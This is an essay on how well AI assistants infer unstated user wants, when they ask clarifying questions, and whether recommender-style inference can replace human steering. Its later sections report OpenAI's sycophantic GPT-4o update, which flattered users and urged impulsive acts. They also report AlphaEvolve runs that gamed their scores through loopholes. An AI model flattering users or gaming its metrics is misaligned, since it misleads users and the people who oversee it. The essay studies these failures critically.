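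GPT-5.1 wrote the new versions using web search, and three people checked and corrected them. This suggests that a model can recover much of what a user left out when specifically asked to. It may recover less when it is only asked to answer.

Letting GPT-5 search the web raised its score on the original questions by 7.6 points, while adding the missing details raised it by 9.6. Choi and colleagues conclude that search cannot make up for what users leave unsaid. That seems too strong for GPT-5, since search produced a gain about four fifths as large. The low scores are also weak evidence about everyday questions, because the researchers had removed those that older models answered well.

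*UXBench* (2026) classified 1,000 assistant responses that users had reacted badly to. Misunderstood intent was the problem in 11.5% of them, compared with 34.3% for wordiness or repetition and 24.8% for incomplete work. Some of the other complaints also involve wrong guesses, since someone who is unhappy with a long answer to a simple question wanted a short one but hadn't said so. The 11.5% also leaves out wrong guesses that users didn't notice.

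### Do stronger models need less explanation?

In *Learning to Prompt* (2025), Lin studied how 500 regular users of Midjourney, a service that generates images from written descriptions, changed their requests when the model improved. Version 4, released in November 2022, produced more realistic and detailed images than version 3 without special instructions. Users responded by writing words such as "realistic" and "detailed" less often.

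But they also used more words about colours and photography, such as "neon color" and "shutter speed", because the new version understood these terms better. They wrote more natural sentences too. With a better model, they no longer had to state what almost everyone wanted, but they had more reason to describe the particular picture they had in mind.

Lin then gave old descriptions to the new version and new descriptions to the old one. Changes in the descriptions accounted for 73% of the change in the images, the new model alone for 20%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 7%. These figures measure how much the content of the images changed, not how much the images improved. Users may also have wanted different pictures by then, which would make their descriptions look more important than they were.

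Many users revised their descriptions after seeing the images. One asked for a book cover on a beach on a rainy day, then put the book in the sand, then added an hourglass and finally made the hourglass small. Even a very strong model probably couldn't infer the small hourglass from the first description. Lin used a mathematical model of this process to estimate that people would need 313% more attempts to get equally good results if they had to plan all their descriptions in advance instead of learning from each image. The estimate wasn't tested in an experiment, but it suggests that much of what users want emerges while they work.

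Other studies give mixed evidence on whether stronger models guess better. Among the older models Yang and colleagues tested, o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, compared with about 37% for Llama 3.3. In the study of Korean questions, the extra details helped GPT-5 Nano more than twice as much as GPT-5, which suggests the larger model had already inferred more of them from the pictures.

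*EverydayBench* (2026) tests much newer models on everyday digital work. Per 100 parts of a task, graders took points off the leading models 16.5 times for failing to recognise what the user needed, and cheaper models 22.3 times. Part of the difference came from needs that a model never looked into. With the same harness, this happened 17.0 times per 100 for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, 11.8 times for GPT-6 Sol and 7.3 times for GPT-6.1 Sol. But all three were about equally likely to look into a need and then leave it out of their report. Price isn't a reliable guide to how often a model overlooks needs, since Claude Haiku 5.5, another cheap model, did so about as rarely as Anthropic's more expensive ones.

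AM-Bench suggests the opposite. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the best of the five models when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth on average when something was unclear. The order stayed the same when the researchers took requests for clarification into account. A model can thus be very good at following instructions but worse than its rivals at handling gaps in them. However, many of the missing details were nearly impossible to infer, so the test is a poor measure of how well these models guess.

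Wen and colleagues report that agents with higher scores on complete questions generally lost more points when details were missing. This is partly because an agent that starts at 84% can lose more points than one that starts at 61%. On the test with the largest differences, all three agents lost a similar share of their original score, 60–65%.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested whether models could choose the right response to a person's preferences, such as asking a question or relaxing a condition. Even for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, only 50.8% of responses passed every check at first. When the researchers spelled out what a response had to contain, 94.4% passed. The model had often made the right decision but left out something the checks required. Some apparent failures of inference may therefore come from graders who expect things that a reasonable user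 wouldn't.

These studies suggest that models guess well when nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as an easy-to-read format. They can also do well when the answer is in a picture, a file or the surrounding code, although they don't always check there. They are much less reliable about conditions that apply only in some situations, the user's particular subject or circumstances, and rules nobody has mentioned.

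Stronger models seem to narrow the gap mainly where they have evidence. A better model is more likely to account for the entry rules on a trip to China and for how hot July can be. It may also be more likely to check the traveller's files for a passport. But if the passport isn't there, it can still only guess the traveller's nationality.

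## When should an assistant ask instead of guessing?

The assistant could ask the traveller's nationality instead of guessing, which would settle the matter in seconds. But a trip depends on dozens of details, and a traveller who had to confirm every one might as well plan the trip alone.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

Asking pays when the expected loss that the answer removes is greater than the cost of the question. Let p be the probability that the assistant's guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of the question. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

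(1 − p) × L > c

In the earlier example, four cheap bookings in the traveller's email made the assistant 80% sure of a low budget. Suppose a wrong plan does the traveller 10 units of harm, counting time, money and irritation, and a question does 1. Guessing does 2 units of harm on average (0.2 × 10) and asking does 1, so the assistant should ask. Without the email, it would have been 60% sure of a middle budget, and guessing would have done 4 units of harm on average. Searching the inbox halved the expected harm from guessing, but the assistant would need to be at least 90% sure to skip the question.

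In a video feed, by contrast, a wrong guess might mean a loss of only 0.1, because the viewer can swipe the video away. Even if 95% of its guesses were wrong, the feed would lose 0.095 per video on average by guessing and 1 by asking. At these values it never needs to ask, and the swipe reveals the mistake anyway.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that choosing between asking and guessing is a special case of the value of information, which decision theorists have studied since the 1950s. They give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

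How much a mistake matters depends on what the assistant is about to do. If it is only drafting a plan, which the traveller can correct in a sentence, a wrong guess may lose 3 units instead of 10. Guessing then loses 0.6 units on average, so the assistant should write the draft without asking. It should ask before it pays for non-refundable hotels.

The calculation changes when many details are missing. In the earlier example of ten details, each 90% likely to be right, the assistant got everything right 35% of the time. If any single error spoils the plan, guessing loses about 6.5 units on average. Asking about one detail raises the chance of getting everything right only to 39%, which reduces the average loss by 0.4 units, less than the 1 unit lost by asking. No single question is worth asking on its own, but a short form covering all ten details is worthwhile if the burden on the traveller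 of filling it in is less than 6.5 units.

Asking doesn't always tell the assistant what the traveller wants, either. If the assistant would still get the plan wrong one time in ten after hearing the answer, asking loses 2 units (1 for the question and 1 for the remaining mistakes), which is no better than guessing. If the traveller has no answer to give, asking loses 3, because the assistant still has to guess after asking.

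### What developers tell their models to do

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The advice appears with the example of the assistant that deletes everything on someone's desktop, where a wrong guess could do a lot of damage. An earlier version listed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among its default guidelines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

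OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention clarifying questions in its summary of the changes, though it refers to some small edits without describing them.

An assistant can also state its assumption and proceed, which is a useful compromise between asking and guessing. Users who read the assumption can correct it if it's wrong, so a mistake does less harm.

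Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes a person's immediate desires, which are what they want from a particular exchange, from their final goals, which are the deeper motives behind the request. The traveller's immediate desire is a seven-day plan, and their final goal might be to celebrate a retirement. Claude has to infer much of this, along with the background desiderata described earlier. But the constitution also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, so Claude will sometimes need to ask.

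OpenAI's passage begins with the action and how much depends on an assumption, which is close to the rule above, while Anthropic's begins with the layers of what a person might want. The phrase "as appropriate" still leaves the model to judge when a question is worth the interruption.

These documents also state aims rather than describe actual behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star", and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to its constitution.

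### How often models ask

Gulati and colleagues gave three models simulated office tasks from the *LHAW* collection, each with a detail missing. The models could ask a simulated user, who would supply it. Out of 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. Since every task had a gap, asking 52% of the time isn't obviously too often, although agents could usually fill some of the gaps without help. GPT-5.2 asked more than Claude but completed 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The researchers suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number, but they also describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific than Claude's. Claude may just have been better at the tasks.

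They also tested when an answer is most useful. In a separate experiment, agents could not ask anything. Instead, the missing detail arrived as a message from the user at a set point, which the researchers measured as a share of the steps the task takes when the request is complete. The clearest results came from short tasks with connected apps. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts:

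| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent with the wrong goal wastes nearly all its work, so it needs to find out early what the user wants. But it can often start before it knows which file to use.

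The full results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. The drop from 33% to 25% in the table is about two cases. In software repair, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the steps succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it.

On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude 50%. Gulati and colleagues consider this much too late for questions about goals. But the models were working on the office tasks, where agents usually failed even with complete requests, and when they received a missing goal made no clear difference.

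Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden.) A simulated user might want a particular toy excavator but begin by saying "I need something to keep him busy". The model could talk to the user for up to 15 turns before committing to a task. In a separate thread that didn't affect the conversation, the researchers had the model rank 15 possible tasks, one of which was correct.

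When models made a guess, they ranked the right task first, on average, in 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of coding tasks. Picking at random would be right 7% of the time, and people doing the same exercise were right 48% of the time. Dai and colleagues write that people beat every model, but their table shows one model at 54% for shopping and another at 61% for coding, so the comparison with people presumably covered a different selection of cases.

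Each model committed to a guess after a similar number of turns in all three settings. GPT-5.4 took one to two and a half turns on average, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, took six to eight and a half. The small model did about as well as GPT-5.4, so its extra turns may have made up for weaker guesses, or most of them may have been wasted.

The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it as low as possible, so the assistants people use may do better.

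### Recognising a gap without asking about it

A model may fail to ask because it hasn't detected that a request is unclear, or it may detect this and answer anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested these two possibilities separately with 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the same models simply had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

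Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made them ask for clarification even less often. The passages made a question easier to answer, but they couldn't show which film the person had in mind.

The gap between recognition and behaviour is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition was a tendency to call any question ambiguous. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, with others of similar age. A wrong answer about Annie would do little harm, so a quick guess may be the right response under the rule above.

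*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives an example with higher stakes. A customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay their rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from their current account, leaving them with overdraft fees. The request seemed complete to the customer because they misunderstood what the chatbot would do.

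Sikes and Sreedharan built planning puzzles around mistakes of this kind. A model received a person's plan, the beliefs behind it and some of their goals, and had to name all the goals. The models were fairly small open ones, and none asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence that models tend not to ask, since their instructions were to name the goals.

In the second half of the study, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another model that knew the goals answered. In a block-stacking puzzle, the share of cases that Gemma 4 got completely right rose from 13% to 42%. But in a puzzle about rovers, Qwen3.5's share fell from 52% to 37%. After hearing the answers, Qwen more often added goals that the person didn't have. Some of the answers were wrong or misleading, as a real user's can be.

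Models may also ask one question and stop too soon. Huang and colleagues tested models on guessing games and logic problems and found that the models usually recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. When a logic problem required two missing facts, models predicted too few about four times as often as too many. Telling them the correct number helped only slightly.

In medical problems where one finding determines what to check next, models that asked questions in the wrong order gave less accurate answers, even when they eventually collected every fact. A poor first question did less harm if the model kept looking for relevant information.

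### Training models to look further ahead

Developers have often trained models on judgements of single replies. A finished itinerary looks more helpful than "What's your budget?", so this kind of training discourages questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by what happens later in the conversation:

1. The model writes several possible replies to the conversation so far.
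2. For each reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. It knows the user's hidden goal.
3. The software scores each continuation for how well the final result meets the goal and how engaging the exchange was, and subtracts a penalty for length.
4. The average score across the continuations becomes the score of the original reply.
5. Training makes the model more likely to produce the replies with higher scores.

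In symbols, the score of a reply m is

score(m) = average over simulated continuations of (success + engagement − length penalty)

Suppose an assistant responds with an itinerary immediately, and three simulated continuations of the conversation score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 because the itinerary suits only one of the simulated travellers. If the assistant asks about the budget first, the continuations score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The itinerary averages 0.5 and the question 0.8, so training favours the question. If the traveller had already mentioned their budget, the question would only add length, and training would favour the itinerary.

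The researchers trained a small Llama model in this way for writing, coding and maths. It performed 18.5% better on average than the best untrained version, but this is a relative gain from a low base. In maths, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time. Telling the original model to ask questions helped less, partly because it then asked unnecessary ones.

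Another approach avoids the extra turn that a clarifying question requires. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to answer several interpretations of a request at once and label each one. For example, if someone asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model gives one answer in which the budget applies to both genres and another in which it applies only to thrillers, and the user picks.

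The training data consists of questions with one or more accepted answers, some of which exist only because annotators disagreed. The model writes up to five pairs of interpretation and answer, and the software matches its answers with the accepted ones. The reward then depends on the type of question:

- **Ambiguous question:** reward = matched answers ÷ accepted answers
- **Clear question:** reward = matched answers ÷ answers the model gave

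If the film request has two accepted answers, a model scores 0.5 for giving one of them and 1 for giving both. If a clear question has one accepted answer and the model offers three, it scores 1/3. The reward for clear questions discourages the model from inventing ambiguity, but the reward for ambiguous requests doesn't penalise extra readings, so the model could still pad those answers.

The trained model covered more of the valid answers than the comparison methods did. Offering several answers at once works best when the answers are short. A traveller could scan two versions of a film list in seconds but would not want to read five week-long itineraries. The number of versions can also grow quickly, since ten unstated details with two options each would give 1,024 combinations.

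### Showing a draft to someone who has no answer

The simulated users in *CollabLLM* have a goal from the start, but Kim and colleagues designed their training method, DiscoverLLM, for people who start without one, like the traveller with no preferred pace.

In one simulation, the user has a tree of possible wants that runs from general to specific. Someone who asks for a poem about an animal might be disposed to prefer a pet, then a cat, then a tabby, but at first they know only that they want an animal. A poem about a dog can lead them to realise that they want a pet, and only then can they discover that they want a cat. Asking "What type of pet?" doesn't help if they haven't thought about it. A poem that narrowly misses what they want also helps a little, because people can learn about their preferences by seeing something they don't want.

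The model earns a point for each want its reply helps the user discover and loses up to one point for length. It has to learn when to offer several options and when to develop one, because the user may not notice a finer preference until they see a more finished draft.

In simulated creative writing, a small Qwen model trained this way uncovered 45% of the wants that counted towards its score, compared with 39% for the same model with instructions but no training. A *CollabLLM* model did slightly worse than its own untrained base model on all three tasks in the study. However, this comparison favours DiscoverLLM because its simulated users were built on the assumption that open questions often fail.

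The researchers also ran a study in which 75 people wrote stories, poems or essays. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the model that had only instructions. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Some participants felt that the trained model anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

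Any reply, including a question, can also influence what the user goes on to want. The simulated users in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) have limited patience. Each question uses up some of it, and a rejected proposal uses up more. A question may also prompt the user to change their mind without saying so. If an assistant asks a traveller whether they mind long train journeys, they may start thinking about flights, and the assistant's earlier conclusions about the route will then be out of date.

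Experts may need to see drafts as much as beginners do. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The mathematicians had to describe a problem and decide how to score solutions. Most began with a brief description that they expected to refine. One deliberately planned little, thinking it "easier to see what it guessed and then try and correct it".

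People work out what they are asking for by running an experiment and changing the request in light of the result, a process the researchers call "intentmaking". Nielsen's *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects* distinguishes among the broad ambition, the criteria for success, and the form that the system can work with. The mathematicians usually knew their broad ambition but had to discover much of the criteria and the form.

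A mathematician used AlphaEvolve to look for a way to slice a shape with as few planes as possible. The system made little progress because the score didn't show whether a failed attempt was close. The mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but a solution for 99% of the edges might look nothing like one for all of them. They settled on a heavy penalty for each missed edge. The mathematician's aim was clear from the beginning, but a question at the start probably wouldn't have produced this scoring rule.

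Guessing first made sense partly because the interface let users test a setup quickly before starting a run that could last for days. These tests didn't catch every misunderstanding. One user's program raised its score by redefining the length of a list, and another found that experiments that seemed to be going well were often exploiting a loophole. Bäuerle and colleagues studied their own company's product without a comparison group. The mathematicians were also experts who could recognise a bad result, whereas someone reading a draft itinerary for a country they have never visited may not know what to correct.

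## Does the success of recommenders show that assistants can do without human steering?

A traveller who can't tell what is wrong with a draft itinerary might prefer to leave the whole trip to the assistant. TikTok's users already leave the choice of videos to software. The argument that assistants could work in the same way has four steps:

1. Recommender systems are good at inferring wants that people haven't stated.
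2. Language models know far more about the world than recommenders do, and can know more about the user.
3. Language models can therefore infer people's intent in general, and not just their taste in videos.
4. People therefore won't need to steer them.

### The case for each step

Recommenders pick a few items out of millions for people who have typed nothing, and they have been better than people's families at predicting which jokes those people would find funny. But MovieLens members predicted their own ratings better than software did. Recommenders are therefore a strong precedent for finding things people will like, but only a weak one for knowing people's tastes better than they do.

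Recommenders are also a poor precedent for assistants that do without human steering. *Chat with the 'For You' Algorithm* (2025) describes a chatbot that gives TikTok users more control over their feeds. With the chatbot, the videos reflected users' interests better, and users felt less exploited. If steering improves even a video feed, the feed's success can't show that assistants don't need steering for harder work.

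Language models have one clear advantage over recommenders because they can often work out why people do things. Amazon's sales records can show that people who buy packing tape also buy bubble wrap, and perhaps light bulbs and smoke detectors. Evans suggests that a language model might infer that these customers are probably moving house and show them ads for home insurance and broadband. He compares existing recommenders to a dog that has learned that the sound of door keys often means a walk but doesn't know what keys are.

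Evans also points out that Google, Amazon, Uber and others each see only part of a person's life. An assistant that shops and browses for someone would see different parts, but he expects its view to be incomplete too. He says he doesn't know how any of this will work.

Understanding why people generally buy packing tape is a real advance, but it doesn't establish why a particular customer bought it. They may be moving house or selling pottery online. An advertiser can tolerate a wrong guess because a wasted ad costs very little. An assistant that wrongly assumed the customer was moving and cancelled their broadband would do real harm.

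Researchers are already trying to make this kind of inference more general. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) argues that a comprehensive assistant must anticipate what people need before they give it an instruction. It tests whether models can infer a person's most probable intents, such as booking a table for two at 7 p.m., from a profile of that person and a series of screenshots from their device. A model that could do this well might help with restaurants, spreadsheets and holidays, whereas TikTok's record of Dev's baking videos would be little use for choosing him a hotel. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) also sees a case for assistants that act before a request is complete, but warns that such help can be intrusive if it is badly timed or based on a poor understanding of what the user wants.

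The claim that models can infer intent "in general" could mean that they do better than chance on most kinds of task, which is plausible. It could also mean that they are reliable enough to act unchecked on every kind of task, and people could stop steering only if that were true. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects with objective answers, like maths, but also says that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. A more intelligent model would still lack that information unless somebody provided it.

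The best evidence that people need to steer less comes from real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on employees' use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

However, Anthropic's data on all users suggest that people may be changing how they steer more than they are giving up steering. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when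 something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

### Five differences between a feed and an assistant

The precedent is most useful where an assistant's work resembles a feed. The China trip differs from an evening of videos in at least five ways:

| | Evening of videos | Week in China |
|---|---|---|
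| Cost of a wrong guess | A few seconds | Money and a week of leave |
| Feedback | A response to each video | Perhaps one overall opinion about dozens of decisions |
| What the system provides | An existing video | A new plan |
| How often the choice arises | Hundreds of times | Perhaps once in a lifetime |
| Undoing a mistake | Swipe | Hard after paying, impossible after going |

Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a mistake such as choosing a bad holiday will do just as much harm. The average harm per task may even rise as people trust models with bigger jobs. Suppose an assistant guesses wrong on 20% of tasks and each mistake does 10 units of harm, for an average of 2 units per task. If a new model halves the error rate but people start giving it tasks where a mistake does 30 units of harm, the average rises to 3. OpenAI also expects ambiguity to do more harm as models become more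 capable and act more independently.

The shortage of feedback is easier to fix. If the traveller gives the trip three stars out of five, the assistant can't tell whether the problem was the heat, the hotels or the pace. But it could learn more from the traveller's edits to the plan, their complaints and the experiences of other travellers. Researchers are also collecting records that link what people do on their phones with what they were trying to achieve. *Act2Intention* (2026) contains 72,511 intentions and more than 700,000 actions across 52 apps, although software generated some of the data.

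More data of this kind should help assistants with common tasks, but it will help less with unusual ones. Like a viewing history, it also doesn't show whether people were happy with what they did.

A conventional recommender relies on other people's responses to the same item, so it has serious difficulty when it must produce something new. If a trip has 30 details with three options each, there are about 200 trillion possible itineraries, and nobody has tried most of them. Language models handle this much better because they can evaluate an untried plan using general knowledge of trains, summer heat and tired children, and they will probably keep improving.

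But a new piece of work can also go wrong in ways that a choice of video can't. AM-Bench showed that an agent can produce a good result while breaking a rule that nobody mentioned. The assistant could make the job more like choosing from a catalogue by preparing three itineraries and letting the traveller pick one, but the traveller would still be steering by making that choice.

A feed also benefits from repetition. Suppose it shows someone 300 videos a day and each has an independent 60% chance of being good. The share of good videos will then be between about 54% and 66% on 19 days out of 20, so the viewer gets a fairly good feed nearly every day. If 60% of the trips an assistant plans are good, two travellers in five have a bad holiday. A better model can improve those odds, but each traveller still takes the trip only once. The comparison with a feed is much more convincing for tasks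 that people give assistants repeatedly, such as sorting email or ordering groceries.

Most of what agents do now seems to be reversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public platform can't be undone (sending an email to a customer, for example). But long jobs contain many actions, and if each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a 200-action job would include at least one irreversible action about 80% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to be concentrated in certain jobs. The 0.8% estimate may be too low for travel or sales, because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

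Companies can make mistakes easier to undo without improving their models' guesses. An assistant can choose refundable bookings, save emails as drafts or wait an hour before sending them. OpenAI's guidance for its models already favours reversible approaches. These measures can't recover lost time, such as a week a traveller spent in the wrong city.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle what someone wants

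Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a system cannot work out what someone wants without further assumptions, however long it observes them. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

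For example, the traveller's four bookings at cheap guesthouses fit both of these descriptions:

- They want cheap rooms and always choose what they want most.
- They want expensive rooms and always choose what they want least.

More bookings won't help, because both descriptions predict a cheap guesthouse every time. The same trick works for any behaviour. Let −R be the reward function with all the scores reversed, and let −p be a planner that reverses the scores before applying p. The two reversals cancel out:

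(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Any behaviour is compatible with any wants, because the planner could produce that behaviour no matter what the person wants.

Most people would reject the self-defeating traveller as a far-fetched explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that it can't be ruled out by Occam's razor, the principle, often used by scientists, of choosing the simplest theory that fits the data. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe something. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds very little to the program, so the self-defeating traveller is about as simple as the sensible one.

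Some wrong explanations of people's behavior are probably simpler than the true one, such as that people always do exactly what they want and never make mistakes. A true explanation would have to describe people's biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the true explanation more complex, but they don't prove it.

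This matters in practice because a feed that ranks videos purely by engagement effectively assumes that people never make mistakes.

Yet people do infer each other's wants. Someone who sees a friend run for a bus and miss it will conclude that the friend wanted to catch it, not to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people often agree about such things, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

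Language models can get these assumptions from their training text, which is full of people describing their aims, regrets and excuses, and from the human judgements developers then train them on. The theorem applies only to systems that observe behaviour without making such assumptions, so assistants may still be able to infer what people want. But it does show that some of what they infer comes from assumptions about people, which may be wrong for a particular user.

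Ordinary assumptions work well for the missed bus but less well for decisions where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people's views of their own values can depend on the order of the questions they are asked. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who puts their career before their relationships. That person's choices look the same whether the person is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

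An assistant could ask this person which it is. But Edelman and colleagues point out that choosing what to ask depends on assumptions too. An assistant could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so it needs some idea of what people value to pick the useful ones.

### Do assistants escape the problem by following instructions?

Dan Shipper, the chief executive of Every, argues in *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* that language models avoid the main problem with recommenders because they respond to what people say. He compares social media to a diner where a customer orders an omelette but gets cake because the waiter saw them looking at it. With an assistant, a person can ask for help to stop doom-scrolling.

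This is a good argument for assistants, but it conflicts with the argument for giving up steering. Shipper trusts assistants because users tell them what they want. If users stopped doing that, an assistant would have to rely more on signals like the customer's interest in the cake.

Assistants learn from users' reactions as well as their instructions. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had trained it partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

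OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version the next day.

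A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, so OpenAI was not just misreading people's behaviour. But someone may sincerely like being told to quit their job, then regret following the advice a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery under control. It also found that memory sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that this was common. So knowing more about a user may occasionally make an assistant flatter them more. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

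An assistant trained on ratings can follow instructions too, so this doesn't refute Shipper. But it shows that an assistant that takes instructions can still have the problems of a feed if its developer also rewards it for immediate approval.

Commercial incentives could have a similar effect. In a comment on Every, Oshyan Greene objects that social media companies could always have taken stated preferences into account, but found it more profitable not to. Greene expects AI companies to make the same choice when they look for new sources of revenue. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't help them.

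*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that the first successful agents will mostly be "platform agents", which follow the business logic of the companies that control them. It contrasts these with "agent advocates", which would serve the user without competing obligations to a platform. Better inference would help both kinds of agent. An agent advocate that knew exactly what the traveller would accept could find them the best hotel for their money, while a platform agent with the same knowledge could find the most expensive one they would accept without complaint.

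### Predicting a choice and having the right to make it

Even an assistant that works only for the traveller needs some authority to act on its predictions. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) examines this problem through "predictive shopping", in which a company uses data about people's past choices to buy things for them before they have chosen them. Most people he surveyed opposed it, but a substantial minority did not.

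He asked about 500 Americans to imagine a bookseller that sent them books it knew they would buy, and a home monitor that ordered goods such as soap and toilet paper when they ran out. People could return anything for a refund or leave the programme.

| | Would sign up | Would approve of it without their explicit consent |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 41% | 29% |
| Household goods | 38% | 31% |

Support was 12 percentage points higher for books and 7 points higher for household goods when people could decide whether to join. The second gap is fairly small given the survey's 4.5-point margin of error. Most people refused to sign up even when joining was voluntary, so consent wasn't their only concern. Respondents read that the bookseller knew what they would buy, but some may not have believed it, and others may enjoy choosing books.

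In a smaller, informal survey of Harvard students, 69% approved of the home monitor even without consent. Sunstein suggested that young people might be more comfortable with such technology. In *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's later book on the subject, Doerfler offers another explanation, which is that the students were probably richer than the other respondents and so had less reason to fear an automatic charge. He cites a finding that 47% of Americans couldn't cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. Even if a monitor correctly predicted that someone would buy toilet paper, it could still charge them two days before payday.

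Doerfler is nevertheless more enthusiastic than Sunstein about letting software choose. Sunstein thinks people should usually choose for themselves when they benefit from learning about new things, or when making the choice matters in itself, as in voting. Doerfler replies that an algorithm could deliberately include some unfamiliar films. He adds that many people vote or pick romantic partners with little thought, so a default based on their predicted preferences might be an improvement.

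That may be true of the quality of the decisions. But people have a right to vote even if they use it carelessly, and a neighbour who knows exactly how they would vote is not allowed to fill in the ballot for them. Anthropic applies a similar principle to everyday requests. If a user wants Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can explain its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way.

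Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that can predict everything a person will do, and it still can't tell which actions are mistakes. Suppose an assistant could predict that well and also knew that the traveller would be delighted with a certain trip. By the rule for asking or guessing, it would gain nothing from a question. That leaves open whether it would still need the traveller's consent.

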